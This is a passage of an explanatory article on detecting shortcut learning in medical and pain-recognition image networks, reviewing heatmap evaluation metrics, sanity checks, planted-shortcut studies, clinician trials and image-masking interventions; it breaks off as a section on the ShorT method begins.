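"Best" here means the mixture with the highest μ_w. Its μ of 0.307 for small objects was three times the even level, so a value well below 0.5 can still be a good result. Meanwhile, an ImageNet heatmap with no preference at all would pass a threshold of 0.5 on average. (The 2.72 is higher than 0.532 divided by 0.322 because the researchers corrected each image before averaging, which gives small objects more influence.)

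The corrected ratio can be high even when most of the relevance lies outside the box. For example, a box that covers 2% of the image and has a μ of 0.1 has a μ_w of 5, although 90% of the relevance is outside it. A pain study should therefore report both ratios and the area of the box.

μ also depends on the choice of LRP rules. On Pascal VOC, with the same network and photographs, the average μ ranged from 0.403 to 0.539 depending on the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used μ to judge the rules, while Rieger and colleagues used it to judge the network, which assumes that the rules work well. We can't tell from a low μ alone whether the network or the rules are at fault.

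### The frames that μ leaves out

The averages in the μ table cover only frames where the Action Unit was present and the network detected it. On UNBC, these are a small minority of the frames where the Action Unit was present or the network reported it. F1 equals 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors), where TP is the number of correct detections and the errors are false alarms and misses. For AU4, 291 correct detections and an F1 of 0.19 imply about 2,500 errors. For AU9, 213 correct detections and an F1 of 0.09 imply about 4,300.

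So the AU9 average of 0.69, one of the highest in the table, is based on only the 213 successes, not the some 4,300 failures. If the background caused false alarms, the heatmaps for those false alarms would show it most clearly, but the average excludes them. Calculating μ separately for correct detections and false alarms would be more useful. A much lower μ for the false alarms would suggest that cues outside the box caused them.

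Two of the three datasets were also training data. A μ computed on training images can reveal a shortcut the network learned from them, but it is weak evidence of how the network will behave on new patients.

An average can also hide a split between two groups of frames. If μ is 0.9 in half of the frames and 0.1 in the other half, the average is 0.5, the same as if every frame scored 0.5. Something like this may have happened for AU4, since some of its example heatmaps highlighted the background and others the brows.

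*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) used photographs from Pascal VOC to compare the relevance outside and inside the object's box for each of the 20 classes. For aeroplanes, most of the relevance was inside, suggesting that the surroundings were not important, but SpRAy later revealed the padding shortcut in aeroplane pictures from the same collection. The two analyses may not have used the same network, but an average can easily hide a shortcut that affects only some images. A histogram of μ or separate averages for each person and recording session would reveal such a shortcut better.

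### Replacing boxes with polygons

A rectangular box doesn't fit the shape of an eyebrow well. Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition* that the earlier box for AU9 even included some background. They replaced the boxes with polygons that follow the landmarks closely and enclose only the skin where the movement should be visible.

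They applied both shapes to an 18-layer network whose F1 scores match those from 2020. On CK+, the results were:

| Action Unit | μ in box | μ in polygon | Polygon divided by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | 0.579 | 0.118 | 0.20 |
| AU6 | 0.432 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| AU7 | 0.499 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| AU9 | 0.492 | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| AU10 | 0.350 | 0.339 | 0.97 |
| AU25 | 0.413 | 0.211 | 0.51 |
| AU26 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
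| AU27 | 0.463 | 0.203 | 0.44 |

Finzel and colleagues read the large drop for AU4 as a sign that the relevance was widely spread, and the tiny drop for AU10 as a sign that the network had learned the right region. Both readings depend on how much of its box each polygon covers, because a smaller shape contains less relevance even if the heatmap stays the same. If the AU4 polygon covers 20% of its box, relevance spread evenly within the box would drop to 20%. If the polygon covers only 5%, the same drop would mean that the relevance is concentrated on the brow. The drop for AU10 may be tiny because its polygon is almost as large as its box.

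Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for area and that the ratio may therefore penalise some Action Units more than others. They also mention that small amounts of relevance across many pixels can add up to a large total. In a 112 by 112 image, for example, a polygon might cover 250 of the 12,544 pixels, with a relevance of 10 for each pixel inside it and 1 for each pixel outside. The heatmap would show a bright brow on a faint background, but μ would be only 2,500 / 14,794 = 0.17. The corrected ratio would be 8.5. Finzel and colleagues suggest ignoring relevance below a threshold as another solution, although the result would then depend on the threshold.

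They also tested a second network, a VGG-16 trained on six datasets including UNBC, on Actor Study participants kept out of its training data. For AU25, its F1 was 0.69, but μ in the polygon was only 0.036. For AU10, its F1 was 0.19, but μ was 0.239, the highest of the 13 Action Units tested. Comparing these μ values with the first network's is risky because Finzel and colleagues used different LRP settings for the two.

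The missing areas also weaken the AU25 result, but they don't explain every low value. For AU17, which raises the chin, μ was 0.008. This would be above the even level only if the polygon covered less than 0.8% of the image, which seems too small for a chin in a cropped face. So the network probably placed most of its relevance elsewhere when it detected AU17.

Relevance outside the expected region could still be on the face. Several Action Units often occur together, particularly in posed expressions. If actors usually part their lips when they raise their eyebrows in surprise, a network can partly predict AU25 from the brows. That would be a shortcut, but a very different one from using the wall behind the actor, and μ does not distinguish the two. Dividing the relevance among the expected region, the rest of the face and the background would separate them with little extra work.

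The boxes introduce another uncertainty. For AU9 on CK+, Rieger and colleagues reported a μ of 0.736 with boxes, while the later paper reports 0.492. The F1 scores are identical, so the network was probably the same. The landmark software changed from SHORE in 2020 to dlib in 2023, and small changes in the LRP settings could also have contributed. The difference of 0.24 is larger than most of the differences between Action Units that the papers interpret. Landmark software is less accurate on people with dementia, so a low μ in those patients could come from a misplaced box even if the network used the right part of the face.

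### Regions in newborn faces

To draw polygons or boxes, someone has to decide in advance where the evidence should be, and the right place may differ between groups of patients. In newborns, Heiderich and Thomaz, in *Reconhecimento automatizado da dor por movimentos faciais de recém-nascidos*, found that a deepening furrow between the nose and the corner of the mouth was the most reliable sign of pain across four datasets. The PSPI formula doesn't score this furrow directly. An evaluation that uses regions drawn for adults could therefore count useful evidence in a baby's face as a mistake.

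*Understanding disagreement between humans and machines in XAI* (Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares several explanation methods on networks that detect pain in newborns. It summarises each explanation over regions of the face, such as the nose and mouth, instead of comparing pixels. It then assesses robustness (whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly), faithfulness (whether it reflects what the network used) and agreement with other methods and with people.

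Explanations based on regions were more stable than those based on pixels, and the methods agreed with one another more. This is partly expected from averaging, because two heatmaps that highlight opposite edges of the mouth have different pixels but the same region. The networks and the human assessors both concentrated on the centre of the face, particularly the nose, mouth and eyes, and agreement was higher for babies in pain than for those who were not.

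Agreement with people is a weak test for shortcuts. Most of the visible detail is in the centre of the face, so a network trained for another task might highlight it too. Pirie and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations could agree less at the pixel level, so a developer who chose the explanation method with the most agreement could get a less accurate account of the network.

Research on animals raises a similar doubt. *A segment-based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* scores how well heatmaps match predefined parts of the face in networks that recognize cat pain, horse pain and dog emotions. The eye area scored highest in all three. This may well be because eyes carry information about both pain and emotion in all these species, but the result would be the same if explanation methods tended to highlight eyes because of their strong contrast. Running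 the same analysis on a network trained with random labels would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Comparing one network's regions with another's

A different approach avoids drawing the correct region at all. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced, starts with a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. It then asks whether the network being tested uses the same parts of the image as a network trained to recognise that shortcut. It needs three networks:

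- the test network, which may have learned the shortcut;
- an attribute network, trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex;
- a baseline network, trained for the same task as the test network but on balanced data, where the attribute doesn't predict the label.

Each network gets a heatmap for every test image. OSCAR divides the image into regions, averages the heatmap within each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. Averaging prevents a region from ranking higher just because it is large. OSCAR then takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network.

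The test and attribute networks may have similar rankings for an innocent reason. If both the pain and the sex of a patient are easiest to see in the middle of the face, both networks will rank the middle highly. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline ranking can explain:

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Here r_TA is the correlation between the test and attribute rankings, r_TB between the test and baseline rankings, and r_AB between the attribute and baseline rankings. Suppose r_TA is 0.72. If r_TB is 0.9 and r_AB is 0.8, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the baseline explains all the similarity. If r_TB is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.66, so the test network shares something with the attribute network that the task alone doesn't explain.

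Achara and colleagues tested this on detecting blond hair in faces, with gender as the shortcut, and on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, both with sex as the shortcut. For faces, the test network was trained on 4,975 images each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. With one common network design, the partial correlations were 0.96 to 0.97 for faces, 0.90 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

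High values alone would prove little, so the researchers gradually added more of the opposite combinations to the training data. As the shortcut became less useful, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy in the worst group rose. But a concept probe predicted gender from the face network almost equally well before and after balancing, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.972. This supports the earlier warning that a network can encode a cue without using it.

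They also reduced the influence of regions that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut and increased the influence of those linked to the task. On faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% in one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% in another. When the regions in the maps were shuffled, the first network averaged only 21.1%, so the location of the regions mattered. On X-rays, the changes were small, from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. The shortcut there may be spread over much of the image, and the fluid does not always appear in the same place.

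OSCAR's significance tests can make a correlation look more certain than it is, because they shuffle the regions as if they were independent. One version of the grid has 196 regions, but the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which has perhaps 49 separate positions in an image of this size, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar values.

None of these experiments tested a pain network, and pain video would be harder. OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, and people in pain often turn their heads, so developers would have to align the faces first. It also needs a label for the suspected shortcut, so it can't test for a cue nobody has thought of. The baseline must be trained on balanced data. In the hypothetical hospital with the bright treatment room, a developer could use the few painful clips from the dim ward and pain-free clips from the treatment room. If all the painful clips came from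 one room, the developer couldn't train a baseline.

### The right place for the wrong reason

Even a very high μ with a small, accurate polygon shows only where the relevance is. In the example of painful X-ITE clips combined with pain-free clips from another dataset, a network could detect the electrodes near the eyebrows instead of a lowered brow. The relevance would fall in or near the AU4 region, and μ could be very high. OSCAR might not reveal this either, because a network that detects electrodes and one that detects lowered brows would rank the same regions highly.

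Closed eyes cause the same difficulty, because the relevance would fall on the eyelids whether the patient was in pain or asleep.

The crease between the eyebrows is another example. Lowering the brow deepens it, but many older people have a permanent crease there even when their face is at rest. A network trained mostly on young volunteers could learn to detect the crease instead of the brow movement, and the heatmap for every correct detection would still place the relevance on the right part of the face. On a ward for older patients, the network could report pain in people who are comfortable, with heatmaps that look just as convincing.

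## How far explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut

A heatmap can help find a shortcut only if it reflects what the network has learned and a person looking at it would notice that something is wrong. Experiments have cast doubt on both conditions. Most used photographs or X-rays instead of pain data, but they tested methods that pain researchers also use.

### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

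Everything a network learns is in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so its heatmaps should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several networks by replacing the weights block by block, starting nearest the output, and comparing the new heatmaps with the originals.

Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. Results were mixed for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained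 visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, but the signs of the pixels no longer matched the original, a difference that someone looking only at the bright areas would have missed.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

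Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. On a face, the sharpest edges are around the eyes, nostrils and mouth. An explanation method that behaves like an edge detector would therefore highlight plausible areas even if the pain network had learned nothing about pain.

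### Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same fault in several versions of LRP and explained how the positive-only rule produces it. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 25% to the other. The explanation for "pain" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the one for "disgust" with all of it on the second.

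| Layers passed | "Pain": first / second neuron | "Disgust": first / second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 75% / 25% | 25% / 75% |
| 3 | 56% / 44% | 44% / 56% |
| 5 | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% |
| 10 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

After ten layers, the explanations for pain and disgust are practically identical, even though the choice between them depends on the last layer. This happens because the positive-only rule multiplies matrices that have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector onto the same line. The last layer can then change only the overall strength or sign of the heatmap, not its pattern.

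Negative relevance can prevent this convergence. If the shares were 150% and −50%, the difference between the two neurons would double at each layer instead of halving. But the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 uses negative relevance and still converged in experiments. Much larger values of α and β avoided convergence but produced noisy heatmaps. The basic rule avoids convergence because, in common types of network, it gives the same result as gradient × input.

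Researchers now mix LRP's rules, which helped to distinguish classes in tests by Kohlbrenner and colleagues. The epsilon rule, applied near the output where the network separates the classes, keeps the negative evidence. But Sixt and colleagues report considerable convergence for a mixture on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, so whether a mixture works seems to depend on the network. Developers of a pain network could check by comparing its heatmaps for "pain" with those for another output on the same image.

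### Criticism of the randomisation test

One weakness of the test is that pure noise does extremely well on it, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two heatmaps of random noise are unrelated, so a method that generated only noise would seem highly sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why they pass the test.

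A good heatmap also shouldn't change completely when someone randomises the top layers. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups of neurons are the same size, but one has activations ten times as large as the other's. If the next layer has random weights, the weaker group has only about a 6% chance of making the larger contribution, ignoring sign. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in one such network, its outputs still correlated with the originals, so similar heatmaps were the right result.

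They also ran a version of pixel-flipping on 1,000 photographs, blurring the 30 regions each method had marked as most important. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. Several of these researchers helped introduce LRP, though the noise argument doesn't depend on that. The blurring test is also limited because the object in an ordinary photograph usually has the strongest edges, so blurring them would lower the score even if the heatmap had come from an edge detector.

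The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed a version of the test that used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. It passed because it highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps of this kind show what information a network used, not scores for individual pixels. If so, a bright eye in a heatmap would mean that the network used information about the eye in its decision, but not that this information raised the pain score.

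Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check and object only to using it to rank methods. A method is still a poor choice for finding shortcuts if its heatmaps do not depend on the network's weights at all, but passing the test is weak evidence that a method finds them well.

### Networks with a planted shortcut

A more direct test is to train a network on a known shortcut and see whether its explanations reveal that shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For a network that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

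They verified that each network really had learned its shortcut. They took images without the tag that the network had put in another class, added the tag, and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any of the three shortcuts. They then compared heatmaps using SSIM. For the hospital tag, the averages were:

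| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks compared on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image.)

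All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they highlighted it almost as much when the network ignored it (second row). A bright area over a suspicious object may therefore be a false alarm. This is another reason for caution about the neck and hair that LIME marked in the pain images of Weitz and colleagues, although the experiment did not include LIME.

The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. A high value means the heatmaps would not alert the developer to the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest value, even though it was best at highlighting a known tag. The other methods produced fairly different heatmaps for the two networks, but two networks trained separately may differ anyway, and nothing in an untagged image would suggest a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed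 the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that classified dog breeds for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw concept scores from TCAV (which uses concept activation vectors), and some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

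People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations seem to have made them somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who had been told which shortcuts to look for, only those with concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The heatmap group still gave it a median of 3.

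### Information that people cannot see

These results might mean that the heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown shortcut, or that people fail to see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to find out which by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They argue that SSIM values are hard to interpret. In their check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the comparison in the third row above, and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991.

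For each planted shortcut, researchers trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple computer-generated shapes. A classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, then predicted from the remaining networks' heatmaps whether each network had been trained with the shortcut. It was right 79.9% of the time for a small square, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. When the heatmaps were for images from the shortcut's class that didn't contain the shortcut, accuracy was between 83.7% and 90.1%.

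The heatmaps did contain information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see. But the classifier had learned from 70 other networks with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had described it in words. A developer who has one pain network and doesn't know what is wrong with it lacks such examples. Training 200 networks is also much easier with simple shapes than with pain video.

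### Enlarged hearts and added artefacts

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three artefacts to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The artefacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting cover over the lower part of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with this proportion and was almost 1 when every positive image had the artefact.

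To check the heatmaps, the researchers used only images where adding or removing the artefact changed the network's answer. They then measured the share of the artefact's pixels that were in the top 10% of heatmap values. This gives a clearer result than comparing heatmaps with a radiologist's outline of the disease, because the researchers knew that the artefact had changed the decision.

SHAP did best among the methods that can explain an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. The tag was small enough to fit inside one of the patches SHAP works with, while the lines ran through many patches. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefacts about equally whether or not the network relied on them, which agrees with the earlier false alarms. Attri-Net had the most balanced results overall, but it is a different type of network, so a pain researcher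 would have to replace the original network to use it. It first draws a map of the evidence for each disease and then bases its decision on that map.

The two planted-shortcut studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that gradient methods did poorly, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues knew where each artefact was and used no human readers, so their experiment shows that SHAP can highlight a visible shortcut, but not whether a doctor would recognise it as one. They describe tests with people as the ultimate assessment.

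### Cues with no place of their own

Age, sex, skin tone, brightness and identity affect most of the face or the whole picture. A heatmap has only one number for each pixel, and that number can't be divided between two cues in the same place. If a pixel between the eyebrows has a relevance of 5, the heatmap looks the same whether all 5 come from a lowered brow or 1 comes from the brow and 4 from wrinkles that indicate the patient's age.

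The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) gives an example from research on COVID-19. A network might use signs of old age in an X-ray to predict that COVID-19 is more likely, because the disease is more common in older patients. This isn't exactly wrong, but a doctor expects the result to reflect signs of disease in the lungs. A doctor who already suspects COVID-19 because of the patient's age could then count age twice. A pain network could lead to the same double counting if most of the faces showing pain in its training data belonged to older people.

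People often can't see the cue even when they know where to look. Achara and colleagues note that networks can recognise sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally can't identify the features they would need to do this reliably. The researchers designed OSCAR for such cases.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested in a randomised study whether clinicians would catch a shortcut by looking at the explanation for each patient. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia,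 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of cases, according to PSNet's summary of the study (2024). Accuracy rose from that baseline by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model (Patient Safety Learning's summary, 2023). Explanations didn't make up for this drop to about 62%.

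University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from this warning, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that it indicated age, and disregard the prediction. Clinicians might respond differently to real patients than to written cases, and those who use one system for months might learn its faults. But in pain assessment, a highlighted brow crease would give a nurse even less reason for suspicion than highlighted bone on a chest X-ray.

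Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the gain could come from looking at the scans again.

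Explanations in words might be easier to use. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed 280 people faces and asked them to predict the answers of a network that recognises emotions. Half of the network's answers were wrong. People who read a list of Action Units, such as "nose wrinkler", understood the network better, whether or not they also saw the areas marked on the face. But a second network produced the list from the first network's internal activations, so the list, like a concept probe, shows which Action Units those activations contain, not which ones determined the answer. If the first network had recognised pain from a pillow, the list could still include a lowered brow.

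Researchers can check whether clinicians benefit from the content of an explanation by giving them false ones. In a study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly shuffled the explanations in ten cases. If nurses made equally good decisions about pain with shuffled explanations, the real ones would not be protecting patients.

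### Where heatmaps remain useful

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of explanation methods to researchers using a method for a question it was not designed to answer. "Does this network use any shortcut?" is such a question, and "Does it use the bed rail?" is much easier to investigate. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class the cue would favour, which here means images with a rail and the output for "pain". Because normal networks also produced false alarms, it makes sense to repeat the test with a network trained on clips where the rail appears equally often with and without pain. If only the first network's heatmaps highlight the rail, the suspicion is much stronger. A concept test for the rail would add a different kind of evidence.

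Heatmaps can also suggest shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but these suggestions need testing in another way. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag and the aeroplane padding by sorting heatmaps, then confirmed, by changing the images, that the models relied on these cues. Before sorting thousands of pain heatmaps, a developer should randomise the network's weights and discard any explanation method whose output stays the same. Even if nothing in the remaining heatmaps looks suspicious, the network still needs testing on altered images and new patients.

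## Testing dependence by changing images and changing patients

An intervention test changes one cue in an image, keeps the rest the same, and measures how the network's output changes. If a pain network relies on bed rails, adding one to a picture of a comfortable patient should raise the pain score. Other tests leave the images alone and change the patients, either by using patients from another hospital or by separately examining those for whom a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. These tests measure reliance more directly than a heatmap does, but an unrealistic edit or a badly chosen hospital can still make the results misleading.

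### Chest X-rays without the lungs

If researchers cover the target region and the network still works, it must be able to use something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tried this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained a CNN to recognise five conditions, in five versions that each saw a different kind of image:

- the full X-ray;
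- the X-ray with the lungs covered along their outline;
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs covered;
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

They then tested every version on all five kinds of image. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the version trained on full X-rays had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were covered. When only the lungs were visible, its AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. It rose to 0.91 when the whole rectangle was visible.

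The network evidently relied on much information from outside the lungs, but some of it may be medically relevant. Fluid collects at the edge of the lung, an area that the outline can exclude and the rectangle includes. The outline can also reveal the diagnosis, because fluid may hide the bottom of a lung and change the mask's shape.

In a second experiment, on photographs of the back of the eye, Sourget and colleagues showed how much information a mask can give a network. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the proportions of the optic disc, but the disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. For a network trained on only the disc, the researchers made the visible area slightly larger in one class of images, and this was enough to raise the AUC to 1.0.

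Covering a whole rectangle hides the shape, but networks trained and tested on X-rays covered this way still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the images. In the images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. One reader and 35 cases are too few for a precise figure, but the networks clearly had information that a doctor would not use.

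If a network trained on partly covered images can still predict the label, the uncovered part contains information about the label, but a network trained on whole images may not use it. Similarly, the pain network did almost as well with only the lower left quarter of the face, but a network that sees the whole face may still rely on the brow.

A developer could cover every face in a pain dataset with a rectangle of the same size, train a new network on the masked images, and test it on new patients. A rectangle is better than a mask that follows the facial landmarks, because that mask would grow when the mouth opened. An AUC well above 0.5 would suggest a shortcut but not prove one, since people in pain also hunch their shoulders and pull away.

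### Ink next to a mole

Researchers can also add a cue without changing the target region. Surgeons often mark skin with violet ink, and Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether these markings affected a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. DeGrave (2024) explains in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that the test compared the network's outputs before and after someone applied the ink to the patient's skin.

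Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity (the share of harmless moles it classifies as harmless). The ink can't change whether a mole is a melanoma, so this is strong evidence that the network relied on the ink. The network probably learned to do this because doctors had marked melanomas more often than harmless moles in the training pictures, although the experiment doesn't test this.

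Whether ink matters also depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that only had to separate two kinds of melanoma, and its developers kept the pictures with ink markings. They considered the markings less of a problem because their data contained no harmless moles. But they acknowledged that doctors might outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often, in which case the ink would still predict the label.

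The same design would suit pain assessment, and nobody would need to be in pain. In the hypothetical hospital with the bright treatment room, a developer could film 20 comfortable volunteers in both the treatment room and the ward. If the pain score was consistently higher in the treatment room, the room would be the cause. This test would show whether the room causes false alarms, but not whether the network also misses pain in the ward.

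### Edited images that look unlike the training data

Editing an image on a computer is easier than putting ink on skin, but the network may respond to how strange the edited image looks, as it may with LIME's grey patches. This could partly explain the AUC of 0.47 for lungs on their own, since the network had not been trained on lungs without a chest around them. The same problem affects one of the external tests by Sourget and colleagues, who ran the networks trained without the rectangle on full X-rays from another hospital. The AUC for effusion was only 0.58, which may be due to the new hospital, but may also be due to the lungs, which were missing from these networks' training images.

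One remedy is to make many meaningless edits of the same size and compare their effect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this with networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They swapped the markers for left and right between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. In another X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they more often appear in the COVID-19 images. The scores convert into probabilities in the same way as in the lighting example:

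| Edit | Score before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marker swapped, image with COVID-19 | 10.00, 4.37 | 99.995%, 98.8% |
| Marker swapped, image without COVID-19 | −13.86, −0.01 | 0.0001%, 49.8% |
| Shoulders moved, image without COVID-19 | −11.24, −4.77 | 0.001%, 0.8% |

For each edit, the researchers also swapped or moved randomly chosen patches of the same size, 1,000 times. The p-values imply that none of the random patches lowered the first score as much as the marker did, and about four in 1,000 matched the effect of each of the other two edits. Results on a random sample of the X-rays confirmed that the networks used both cues.

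None of the three edits changed the network's answer at a threshold of 50%, although one came very close. A developer who had recorded only "COVID-19" or "no COVID-19" would have concluded that neither cue mattered. Recording the score is better, particularly when a network may be using several cues and losing one is not enough to change the answer.

Another remedy is to have a second network make the edit look natural. This produces a counterfactual image, a version of the original that shows what would have to be different for the output to change. Sourget and colleagues describe two recent methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Weng and colleagues' method edits only the area inside an automatically generated mask. In Pérez-García and colleagues' method, the user marks which area should change and which should stay the same, and describes the change in words.

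However, generated images can contain new cues. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues altered the contrast in half of 46,894 normal chest X-rays and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because none of the images showed disease, the network could only learn to detect contrast. They trained another network to detect sharpness in the same way.

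The contrast network had an AUC of 0.05 on 1,000 real X-rays and 943 realistic ones from an image generator. It separated the two groups almost perfectly, because an AUC of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.95 with the ranking reversed. The AUC for sharpness was 0.37, a weaker separation.

If a developer removes a bed rail with an image generator and the pain score falls, the cause may be a change in contrast introduced by the generator. Passing the original image through the same generator without removing the rail gives a better comparison. When the edit touches the face, people trained to score Action Units should also check that the expression has stayed the same.

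### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

Age is hard to add or remove with an edit, because it affects the whole image. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the network instead. Their method, called ShorT, trains many versions that encode age to different degrees and checks whether the versions that encode it more strongly also treat patients of different ages less equally. For effusion on chest X-rays, the steps were:

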